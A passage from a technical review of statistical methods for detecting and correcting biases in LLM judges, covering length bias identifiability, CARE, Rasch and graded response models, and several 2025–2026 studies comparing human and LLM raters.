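For example, suppose that 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct. A judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, whatever their length. A human rater accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Neither has any bias about length, but their labels would give these results:

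| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, when the human rejected the answer | 42% | 25% |
| Judge accepts, when the human accepted the answer | 88% | 80% |
| Human accepts, when the judge accepted the answer | 86% | 70% |
| Human accepts, when the judge rejected the answer | 37% | 16% |

The judge appears too generous to long answers in the top two rows and not generous enough in the bottom two. The problem therefore does not depend on the linear model or on normally distributed scores.

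If the human error rates are known, the correction takes two equations. Let $A$ be the share of long answers that are correct and accepted by the judge, and $B$ the share that are incorrect and accepted by the judge. The judge and the human both accept 65.2% of long answers, and the judge alone accepts 10.8%, so

$$
0.9A + 0.1B = 0.652, \qquad 0.1A + 0.9B = 0.108.
$$

The solution is $A = 0.72$ and $B = 0.04$. The human accepts 74% of long answers, so by the Rogan–Gladen correction $(0.74-0.1)/(0.9-0.1) = 80\%$ are correct. The judge therefore accepts $0.72/0.80 = 90\%$ of correct long answers and $0.04/0.20 = 20\%$ of incorrect ones. The same calculation for short answers gives the same two rates, so the apparent bias disappears.

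This correction assumes that, given the true answer, the judge and the human make mistakes independently. The assumption fails if both accept the same persuasive but wrong answers. The correction also requires the human error rates, which analysts usually estimate from a set of answers that experts have checked carefully. Choi and colleagues note that collecting more ordinary labels does not remove the uncertainty about these rates. If the rates are unknown and each answer has only one human label, the data generally do not determine how many answers are correct. Chatbot Arena votes are even harder to correct for error because they express preferences, so experts have no correct answer to check them against. The closest substitute would be the majority view of a large panel of users.

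## Separating bias from quality without human labels

Bridge can separate a judge's bias from answer quality because human labels provide information about each answer that does not come from the judge. Developers often have only the judge's verdicts, and many still try to remove its biases, usually by adding features such as length to a Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this cannot work if every answer has its own unknown quality, because the judge's choices are then equally compatible with any amount of bias.

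### Why comparisons cannot measure the bias

The model gives each answer a quality $q$ and a feature $x$, for example 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. When the judge sees answer A first, the probability that it prefers A to B is

$$
\sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma(x_A - x_B) + \kappa\big).
$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures the judge's bias towards the feature, and $\kappa$ measures its preference for whichever answer comes first. $\gamma$ resembles Bridge's gap coefficient, except that it is measured against the model's own quality score instead of human ratings.

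Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from the bias:

$$
(q_A + \delta x_A) - (q_B + \delta x_B) + (\gamma - \delta)(x_A - x_B) = q_A - q_B + \gamma(x_A - x_B).
$$

The two changes cancel, so every probability stays the same, whatever the value of $\delta$. Suppose A is terse, B is elaborate and there is no position bias. All three of these explanations fit the judge's choices equally well:

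| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bias towards elaboration | Probability that the judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, but the judge likes elaboration | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| B is better, and the judge has no bias | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B is much better, but the judge dislikes elaboration | 1.0 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.60 |

The judge's choices determine only the apparent quality of each answer, $s = q + \gamma x$, relative to the others. In every row, the apparent quality is 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B. A third answer would add an apparent quality but also an unknown true quality, so there would still be one unknown too many.

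Xu and colleagues stress that the mathematics is not new, since psychometricians and economists have long known that a free effect for each item absorbs any fixed feature of the item. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) gives a general condition for covariate coefficients to be identified and mentions fixed attributes of the competitors as a simple case that fails it.

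Xu and colleagues also checked the result on real verdicts from four open models. They fixed the bias at several values up to one unit either side of the estimate and refitted all the other parameters each time. The log-likelihood did not change to four decimal places in any of the 48 judge-pools, each consisting of a set of answers and one judge's verdicts on them. The largest pools had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, but the extra comparisons gave no more information about the bias.

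The proof guarantees this result for any verdicts, even random ones, so the test illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it. The test is still useful for checking a planned analysis, as long as the analyst refits the qualities whenever the bias changes. If the qualities stay fixed, the fit gets much worse and the bias wrongly appears to be identified.

### Why position bias is still identified

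Position bias can be separated from quality because the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in another, whereas its length stays the same. Suppose B's apparent quality is 0.4 higher than A's and the position bias $\kappa$ is 0.5. When A comes first, the log-odds that the judge picks the first answer are $-0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1$. When B comes first, they are $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. Averaging the two cancels the difference in apparent quality and leaves $\kappa = 0.5$. Home advantage in sport can be separated from team strength in the same way, because each team plays some games away.

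Correcting for position bias does not remove a judge's bias toward elaborate answers. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and took the majority verdict, but this did not make the judges better at finding the best answers.

The length coefficient is also identified if the regression estimates one strength for each language model instead of one quality for each answer. Length-controlled AlpacaEval takes this approach, and *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, applies it to human votes. A language model's strength is the same for every prompt while the length of its answers varies, so the regression can compare its long answers with its short ones. But the coefficient still includes any real difference in quality between them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and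 more accurate. Their correction moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is impossible to tell from the votes how much of the credit it removed was for style alone.

### How a prior chooses the split

Software will usually report a bias estimate even when the data contain no information about the bias, because the estimate also depends on the prior. The prior is a probability distribution that describes what the analyst assumes about the parameters before seeing the data. Xu and colleagues use normal priors centred on zero for both the qualities and the bias. When many splits between quality and bias fit the verdicts equally well, the software reports the one that the prior makes most probable.

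If the apparent qualities of $N$ answers are known, that estimate is

$$
\hat\gamma = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, x)}{\text{Var}(x) + v_q/(N v_\gamma)},
$$

where $v_q$ and $v_\gamma$ are the prior variances of quality and bias. Suppose half of 30 answers are elaborate and their apparent quality is 1.2 higher on average. With the variances that Xu and colleagues use, 1 and 10, the estimate is 1.18. The model therefore attributes almost the whole difference to bias, and it would do so even if the elaborate answers really were better. A much smaller $v_\gamma$ would attribute most of the difference to quality instead, again without any evidence.

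The prior treats quality and the feature as uncorrelated. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022) explicitly make the same assumption in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, where each competitor's intrinsic score must be uncorrelated with its features. This is harmless in their model because they define the intrinsic score as whatever the features do not explain, and they can still rank competitors by the intrinsic score plus the features' effects. The assumption becomes a problem when an analyst calls the intrinsic score "quality" and the features' effects "bias".

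Length residualisation makes the same assumption without a Bradley–Terry model. The analyst regresses the judge's scores on length and keeps only the part that length does not predict. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve instead of a straight line. They applied this method to 33 reward models, which score answers during language model training, and raised the models' average score on RewardBench by 3.11 points. The method took 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the expected difference in true quality between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths.

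### Fifteen judges and the best five answers

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers designed to satisfy the assumption. Each pool contained 30 overviews of the Moon, each with six statements drawn from a list of true and false ones. An overview's quality was its number of true statements minus its number of false ones, and exactly five overviews were entirely true. About half of the overviews also had an authoritative-sounding but uninformative clause after each statement, and the researchers kept the correlation between the presence of these clauses and quality below 0.12.

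Fifteen judges compared every pair in both orders. The outcome was top-k recall, here the share of the five entirely true overviews that ended up in the top five:

| Judge | Pools | Estimated bias | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
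| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheap judges at the top of the table. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are individually statistically significant. The exact test that Xu and colleagues used cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with five pools or fewer, however large the gain. The average gain across the five judges, 0.24, is significant when each judge counts as one observation. Llama's recall also rose from 0.46 to 0.72 in ten further pools about Python and algorithms.

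The seven judges with perfect recall had no room to improve, but their bias estimates are all positive. The bias was too small to push a worse answer into the top five, though it might still matter among answers whose quality differs by less than the effect of a false statement. Two of the seven, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, judged only one pool each.

Correction can also do slight harm when the judge has little bias, as with Claude Haiku 4.5. For a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79 because chance differences between elaborate and terse answers looked like bias.

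Simple length residualisation did as well as the full model, with an average recall of 0.85 for both across the five cheap judges. We would expect this from the formula for $\hat\gamma$, because with these priors $\hat\gamma$ differs from an ordinary regression coefficient by only about 1%. The full model has other advantages, such as estimating position bias at the same time and measuring the uncertainty of the ranking.

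In a separate test with pairs of answers equal in content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time, although it marked down obvious padding. This does not contradict its negative length gap in Bridge, because that gap is measured against human preferences rather than a count of true and false statements.

### When the correction does harm

If longer answers really are better, the correction removes some of their quality along with the bias. A short calculation shows how the balance changes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between quality and the feature, and let $k$ be the standard deviation of $\gamma x$ divided by that of quality, for a judge that favours the feature. The judge's scores then have the following correlations with true quality:

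$$
\text{uncorrected: } \frac{1 + k\rho}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 + 2k\rho}}, \qquad \text{residualised: } \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.
$$

With $k = 1$ and $\rho = 0$, the correction raises the correlation from 0.71 to 1. At $\rho = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.87 with or without the correction, and at $\rho = 0.7$ the correction lowers it from 0.92 to 0.71. The value of $\rho$ at which the correction stops helping rises with the strength of the bias, from about 0.37 for $k = 0.5$ to about 0.63 for $k = 3$. It never exceeds 0.71, so when quality and length are more closely related than that, the correction lowers the correlation however strong the bias is.

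Xu and colleagues found the same pattern for top-k recall in simulations. The crossing point was between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. Developers cannot use these figures as a threshold, because without trusted labels they know neither the strength of the bias nor the correlation.

The correction lowered recall on two existing datasets. On SummEval, which has human scores for machine-written summaries, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, and correcting for word count lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven ranked answers to each prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence of harm because the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which also favors detailed answers, so the correction may have removed a bias that the judge and the reference shared.

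Annotators supplied the correct choice for each pair of answers in LLMBar, and in its adversarial subsets the worse answer is superficially attractive. In the Neighbor subset, the longer answer is correct in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%. Xu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the correct choice from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting between the answers. This raised agreement with the correct choices from 0.58 to 0.86 on Neighbor and from 0.63 to 0.80 on the adversarial Manual subset. Agreement hardly changed on the ordinary pairs (0.94 to 0.93).

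This regression works because it uses the correct choices, just as Bridge uses human labels. Xu and colleagues make clear that it is therefore not an example of correction without labels. The size of the gain on Neighbor is also weak evidence about ordinary answers, because on Neighbor a rule that always chose the shorter answer would be right about 87% of the time without a judge.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

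Developers who control how answers are presented can make the bias identifiable. They write a terse and an elaborate version of each answer and model both as having the same quality. When the judge compares the two versions, quality cancels, and the log-odds that it prefers the elaborate one are $\gamma + \kappa$ if that version comes first and $\gamma - \kappa$ if it comes second, which average to $\gamma$. The proof of non-identification no longer applies, because adding $\delta x$ would give the two versions different qualities.

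Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts with and without this restriction. The table shows how much the log-likelihood changed as the bias varied by up to one unit either side of the estimate:

| Answers, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality for each version (nats) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same quality for both versions (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

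If the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic, 172.7 nats corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05 for the bias, and 10.8 nats to about 0.2. Both are probably too small, because the calculation treats thousands of verdicts on the same 80 texts as independent.

The design replaces an assumption about all answers with the narrower assumption that the rewriting leaves quality unchanged. This is reasonable when the added clauses are written to contain no information. But if the longer version explains a difficult step, the judge's preference for it is partly a response to quality. The estimate also applies only to the kind of elaboration tested, and measuring Bridge's gap this way would require human ratings of both versions.

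The same method works for other biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) held quality constant and changed only the label that told the judge whether a selection was its own. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of the real source. Without labels, the preference for their own work disappeared. The task was designed to keep judges from recognising or favouring their own writing style, either of which may also cause self-bias in ordinary evaluations.

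### Using a few trusted labels to decide

When rewriting is impractical, a small set of trusted comparisons can show whether the correction helps. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected model agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule on 60 pools, drawing 100 different sets of trusted labels for each:

| Trusted labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
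|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction applied, feature unrelated to quality | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
| Correction applied, feature related to quality | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall, feature unrelated to quality | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The rule applied a harmful correction in only two of 6,000 decisions with five labels and in none with ten or more, although 60 pools are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. It was worse at recognising when correction would help, missing about two-fifths of the opportunities even with 40 labels. Recall reached 0.76, compared with the 0.85 that correcting every one of these pools would have achieved. The low rate of harmful corrections with five labels suggests that ties counted against correction, because with so few labels the two models must often have matched the same number of labels.

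The labels can come from people or from a stronger judge. Forty labels from a stronger judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as all the cheap judge's comparisons for one pool, but developers can reuse the decision for similar tasks. But if the stronger judge also favors elaboration, the rule will tend to leave the bias in place.

The rule also doesn't estimate how large the bias is. It applies either no correction or the full one, but when length is partly a sign of quality, the best correction is somewhere in between.

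### Why adding more judges is not enough

Developers might hope that several judges together could reveal what one cannot. But suppose judge $j$ responds to quality with strength $a_j$ and to the feature with strength $\gamma_j$. Then

$$
a_j q + \gamma_j x = a_j (q + \delta x) + (\gamma_j - a_j \delta)\,x,
$$

so the original proof works for any number of judges. Each judge's bias changes by a different amount, but all their scores stay the same.

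Averaging the judges does not remove a bias they share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made them about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and the nine judges were about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen on less than one item.

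In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to use these correlations. They assume that a few hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders such as length or style, which the analyst doesn't have to measure or name. The method has two versions.

### CARE-SVD: separating perpendicular factors

The version for continuous scores, CARE-SVD, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. This matrix shows which pairs of judges remain related once all the other judges are taken into account. CARE-SVD splits it into two parts:

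$$
\Sigma^{-1} = S - L.
$$

The matrix $S$ contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model, and is sparse (most of its entries are zero). The matrix $L$ contains the influences that many judges share and has low rank, so a small number of factors can explain it. The algorithm then finds the main directions of $L$. Each direction is a list of weights, one per judge, that shows how strongly a factor affects each judge. CARE-SVD assumes that the strongest direction represents quality and uses that direction's weights to combine the judges' scores.

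Zhao and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct directions under three main conditions. The factors must be independent given the judges' scores, they must differ in strength, and their weights must be perpendicular, meaning that for any two factors, the products of each judge's two weights add up to zero across judges. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of answers and is larger when two factors are nearly equal in strength. Small departures from perpendicularity cause small errors.

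These conditions bring back the assumption that Xu and colleagues criticise. When the judges' remaining errors are independent and equally large, the conditions imply that quality and the confounders are uncorrelated. They also exclude a very common kind of bias. If several judges give positive weight to both quality and length, and none gives length a negative weight, the products of their quality and length weights cannot add up to zero. In the extreme case where every judge gives length half as much weight as quality, all of them measure $q + 0.5x$, and CARE-SVD would report that sum as quality.

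The fitted directions are always perpendicular, even if the true ones are not, so the output cannot be used to detect that the condition has failed. The proof also does not determine the order of the factors, so treating the strongest one as quality is a separate assumption, which fails if the judges agree more about style than about substance. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, most of the scores depended only on a confounder, and the accuracy of CARE-SVD fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger.

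### CARE-Tensor: finding four groups of answers

The other version, CARE-Tensor, assumes that quality and the confounder each have two levels. If the confounder is length, for example, answers fall into four groups: good and long, good and short, bad and long, and bad and short. The algorithm divides the judges into three sets whose errors are independent within each group of answers. For each choice of three judges, one from each set, it multiplies their scores for each answer and averages the products over all the answers. Under further technical conditions, these averages determine the size of each group and the average score that each judge gives it.

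This method improves on CARE-SVD because it allows quality and length to be correlated. The four groups can be any size, so the method can in principle discover that, for example, 40% of the answers are good and long but only 10% are good and short. However, it measures quality more coarsely, and it requires the judges to divide into three independent sets, which is doubtful when so many share the same mistakes.

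The averages still do not show which groups are good. CARE-Tensor identifies the good groups using the strongest direction of $L$, or a few labelled answers if the developer has them. In the simulation where CARE-SVD failed, CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but Zhao and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct division of the judges and used labelled examples to identify the groups.

### How well CARE works

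Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 tasks, with panels of small open models as judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six tasks with numerical scores. The largest improvement they report, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on the UltraFeedback dataset. Its error was between 3% and 25% lower than that of the best alternative on each task.

The results for choices between two categories were less consistent. The table shows accuracy, with the best of seven other methods chosen in hindsight:

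| Dataset | Simple average | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 0.690 | 0.739 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| PKU-BETTER | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-SAFER | 0.717 | 0.735 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP | 0.634 | 0.644 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize | 0.683 | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

Either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor is the most accurate method on five of the six datasets, but developers without labels could not tell which of the two would be more accurate. CARE-Tensor looks safer for this kind of task because it beats a simple average on all six datasets, while CARE-SVD does worse than the average on three.

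Better accuracy doesn't prove that CARE has separated quality from bias, since giving more weight to the better judges would also improve accuracy. Two other experiments test the separation more directly. In one, Zhao and colleagues added a program that scored answers by length to a panel of language models and human raters. CARE-SVD gave this program a weight of 0.74 on its second factor and 0.10 on the quality factor. The test was favourable to CARE-SVD because a judge that responds only to length fits the perpendicularity condition well.

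The other experiment used answers from an earlier study that had added fake citations without changing the substance. These citations changed the combined score by an average of 0.23 points with CARE-SVD and 0.33 with simple averaging. For emojis and decorative formatting, the changes were 0.38 and 0.51. CARE-SVD therefore reduced the influence of these features by about 25–30%, though some of the reduction could come from a narrower spread of scores.

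Zhao and colleagues describe an extension that replaces the continuous scores with an ordered logit for each judge, but they do not use it in their main experiments. They also say CARE needs no correct labels, although in their experiments they chose its settings using its performance on a labelled 15% of each dataset. For a dataset of 5,000 items, that is 750 labels, more than twice as many as Maia Polo and colleagues used in their largest test of Bridge's predictions.

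## Models that put human and LLM raters on one scale

Bridge treats human raters as the standard and compares one LLM judge with them at a time. Exam boards have a more general problem, because many markers each grade some of the scripts and none of them is the standard. Psychometric models for this problem assign each answer one latent quality and describe each rater, human or LLM, by how that rater's scores depart from it.

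### The many-facet Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, devised the original model for tests with right and wrong answers, and John Michael Linacre extended it to raters in 1989. When rater $r$ scores answer $i$ on criterion $j$, the model compares the probabilities of two neighbouring ratings:

$$
\ln \frac{P(Y = k)}{P(Y = k-1)} = q_i - d_j - s_r - t_k.
$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $d_j$ is the difficulty of getting a high rating on the criterion, and $s_r$ is the rater's severity. The threshold $t_k$ sets how hard it is to move from rating $k-1$ to rating $k$. Some studies use the prompt in place of the criterion.

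In one example, an answer has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. A rater with severity 0 gives ratings of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, for a mean of 1.40. A rater with severity 1 gives them with probabilities 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, for a mean of 1.00.

Unlike Bridge, the Rasch model gives each rater a single severity score, so the difference in severity between two raters is the same for every answer. The model assumes that all raters have the same slope and thresholds, so it can't represent a judge that separates good answers from bad ones more sharply than people do, or one that avoids extreme ratings.

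Rasch thresholds can also help check the rating form. Bridge's cutoffs must increase, but Rasch thresholds can come out in the wrong order. When they do, some middle rating is never the most likely one. For example, with thresholds at 1 and −1, an answer of quality 0 gets the middle rating only 16% of the time. Having thresholds in the wrong order suggests that the form has more categories than the raters can use.

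### The graded response model

The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, gives each rater a slope and a full set of cutoffs:

$$
P(Y \ge k) = \sigma\big(a_r (q_i - b_{rk})\big).
$$

The slope $a_r$, or the rater's discrimination, measures how strongly the ratings respond to quality. A severe rater has high cutoffs $b_{rk}$. Calibration-only Bridge is a special case with two raters. People together count as one rater, with a discrimination of 1 and cutoffs $\alpha_k$, and the judge is the other, with a discrimination of $\beta$ and cutoffs $\eta_k/\beta$.

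The advantage over Bridge comes from having more raters. Suppose three raters' scores are continuous, with $Y_r = a_r q + e_r$, independent errors and a quality variance of 1. The covariance between raters 1 and 2 is then $a_1 a_2$, and similarly for the other pairs, so

$$
a_1^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_3)}{\text{Cov}(Y_2, Y_3)}.
$$

Covariances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 give discriminations of 1, 0.6 and 0.5. The remaining variance in each rater's scores is noise. Two people and a judge are therefore enough to estimate the judge noise that Bridge omits, as long as the three make independent errors. An analyst could then add a length term for the judge alone to get a gap coefficient that accounts for that noise.

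The assumption of independent errors is doubtful when most raters are language models, because they share many mistakes. The model's quality estimates would then include some of these shared mistakes. The Rasch model has the same weakness. When every rater scores every answer, its estimate of an answer's quality depends only on the total of the ratings, so in a panel of 17 LLM judges and eight people, the judges have 68% of the weight.

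### What links the raters' scales

Suppose people rate one set of answers and an LLM judge rates another, and the judge's average is a point lower. The judge may be stricter, or the answers it rated may be worse. With these ratings alone, the Rasch model can't distinguish the two explanations, because adding the same constant to the judge's severity and to the quality of every answer it rated leaves the probability of each rating unchanged.

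Having raters score some of the same answers removes this ambiguity. Two raters with no answers in common can still be compared if a third rater shares answers with each of them. The analyst must still choose a zero point, usually by setting the average severity to zero or by naming a reference rater.

If an analyst fits human and LLM ratings separately, each fit has its own zero point. The results can show whether the two groups order the answers alike, but not which group is stricter. In the graded response model, the scale's unit is also arbitrary, so the spread of answer quality can't be compared between the fits either.

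In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compare separate and linked scales for hate speech. In their human data, 11,143 annotators rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions. A scale built from the LLM ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

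Comparing the difficulty of the questions first required shifting one scale until the human and LLM scales agreed on the sentiment question. After the shift, dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further from the other questions on the LLM scale than on the human scale, so the LLMs needed more extreme comments than humans did before they agreed that these labels applied. Because the sentiment question links the two scales, if LLMs also treat it differently from humans, every other difference is wrong by the same amount.

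In a second analysis, they avoided the problem by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at their human values and estimating only the LLMs' severities and the thresholds. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, which here means they identified signs of hatefulness more readily. Across 33 models, severity rose with general capability (correlation 0.52).

Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term for each combination of LLM and question. These terms resemble Bridge's gap coefficients because they measure how a feature changes an LLM's ratings when the human-based score stays the same. Thirty of the 90 terms were significant. The LLMs were generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal than their overall severity implied, but all nine were more likely than it implied to apply the overall hate speech label.

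Similar terms for the group that a comment targets were significant in 82 of 126 cases. For comments about Muslims, all nine LLMs had a lower threshold for hatefulness than the human scale predicted. These target-group results are more vulnerable to noise in the human ratings than the severity results. The severity analysis used 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each, but the target-group analysis used 5,990 comments, some with only four annotators. If comments about one group are more hateful on average, noisy human scores would make the LLMs appear too harsh on comments about that group.

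### How many shared answers a judge needs

Sunkavalli used the pooled human score as the reference rater in the study of essay judges. The choice of reference affects only the zero point for severity. Measuring severity from the average judge instead did not change the judges' order or their 219-point spread.

Correcting for an LLM judge's severity takes only a few human-scored essays, because 10 give most of the improvement that 100 do. Without correction, the judges' typical error on new essays was 191 points out of 1000. Subtracting each judge's average difference from human scores reduced the error to 167 when that average was estimated from 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which no severity term can remove.

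Treating a judge's severity as constant is also only an approximation. Judges were harsher on the better essays in two of four English essay sets, showed no such pattern in a third, and showed the reverse in the fourth. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human rater's score and measured the judges against a second rater, so noise in a single rating can't explain these results. Severity can change when a provider updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a developer must link each new version to the human scale again.

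### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a family of regressions for evaluating language models and their graders together. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The basic model is an ordered logit with one set of cutoffs for everybody and a latent score of

$$
Z = \mu + g_r + m_\ell,
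$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $g_r$ is the effect of the grader and $m_\ell$ is the effect of the model that wrote the answer. With one person and one LLM judge, the grader effects are equal and opposite, so the printed coefficient is half the difference between them.

The framework bases an answer's quality on the model that wrote it and, in a larger version, also on the question, rather than estimating quality separately for each answer. It therefore works with few ratings per answer, but it treats an unusually good answer from a weak model as noise.

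To measure self-bias, the regression includes a term for every combination of grader and model. Suppose judge A rates model A's answers 1.2 units above model B's on the latent scale, judge B rates them 0.2 above, and a person rates them 0.6 above. Relative to the person, judge A favours its own model by 0.6 and judge B favours its own by 0.4. Without the person, the data would determine only the sum of the two biases, 1.0. The software would still print a value for each combination, but the priors would partly determine it.

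With several graders, the framework uses partial pooling. It assumes that human graders' effects come from one normal distribution and LLM graders' effects from another, and estimates the average and spread of each. It pulls the estimate for a grader with few ratings towards the group average. For example, if human graders' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and one grader appears to be 1.0 above average with a standard error of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5. With a standard error of 0.1, it becomes 0.96.

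For pairwise choices, the model includes a separate slope for each grader on the difference in length between the two answers. Magda Dubois and colleagues interpret a positive slope as a preference for length regardless of quality. This interpretation is too strong, because the model doesn't include a measure of each answer's quality, and longer answers may be better.

The difference between the judge's slope and the human slope is more informative. In the linear model used earlier for judge noise, the judge's slope on length is $\beta\rho + \gamma$ and the human slope is $\rho$, so the difference is

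$$
\gamma + (\beta - 1)\rho.
$$

When $\beta = 1$, this equals the gap coefficient however noisy either rater is, since neither rating is a predictor. But a judge with $\beta = 2$ and no length bias would show a false gap of $\rho$. Partial pooling also pulls the two slopes together, making a real gap look smaller.

All the examples use simulated data, such as 100 answers that an imaginary researcher and an LLM judge both grade from 1 to 10. They show how to fit and read the models, but provide no evidence about how real judges behave. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests that the graders hardly agree. Alpha rises substantially after the researcher removes each grader's average effect, so most of the disagreement was a difference in severity. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a short guide to the framework, adds that the same approach works for pass-or-fail results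 and for counts, such as the number of mistakes in an answer.

### Testing a judge with small changes to its prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the graded response model to one judge at a time. They treat four versions of the prompt as raters: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They test seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, dialogue, general answers and images.

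The first phase needs no human labels and has two criteria. First, the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error should exceed 0.7. The second criterion concerns how tightly answers with the same rating cluster on the quality scale. The standard deviation of this measure across prompt versions should be less than 10% of its mean.

No judge met both criteria on every task. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not for their coherence, where the variation between prompts was 29%. For images, the first measure was high (0.80 to 0.96), but the variation between prompts ranged from 16% to 132%. More detailed instructions generally reduced the variation on dialogue.

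A judge that passes is consistent but may still be inaccurate. If the judge rewards length under all four prompts, that reward becomes part of the model's estimate of quality. The test can also miss some inconsistency. A typo that made the judge stricter about every answer would shift the cutoffs but might hardly change the clustering.

The second phase compares the judge's quality estimates with those from human scores. One measure is the judge's gap in quality between typical answers with the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the same gap for people. The ratio was above 1 for nearly every judge and task, and reached 4.4 for image quality. Choi and colleagues conclude that judges perceive wider differences in quality than people do.

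A simpler explanation for a high ratio may be that the judge rarely gives extreme ratings. The model fixes the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of quality match people's, but people give each of the top and bottom ratings to 20% of answers and the judge gives each to only 2%. The typical top-rated and bottom-rated answers are then 2.56 units apart for people and 4.65 for the judge, a ratio of 1.8.

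They treat the other measure, the distance between the two distributions of quality estimates, as a sign of leniency or strictness. But if both fits assume an average quality of 0, a judge that is stricter about every answer has higher cutoffs and nearly the same quality estimates. Detecting strictness would require fitting the judge's and the people's ratings together.

### Do people and judges find the same summaries hard to rate?

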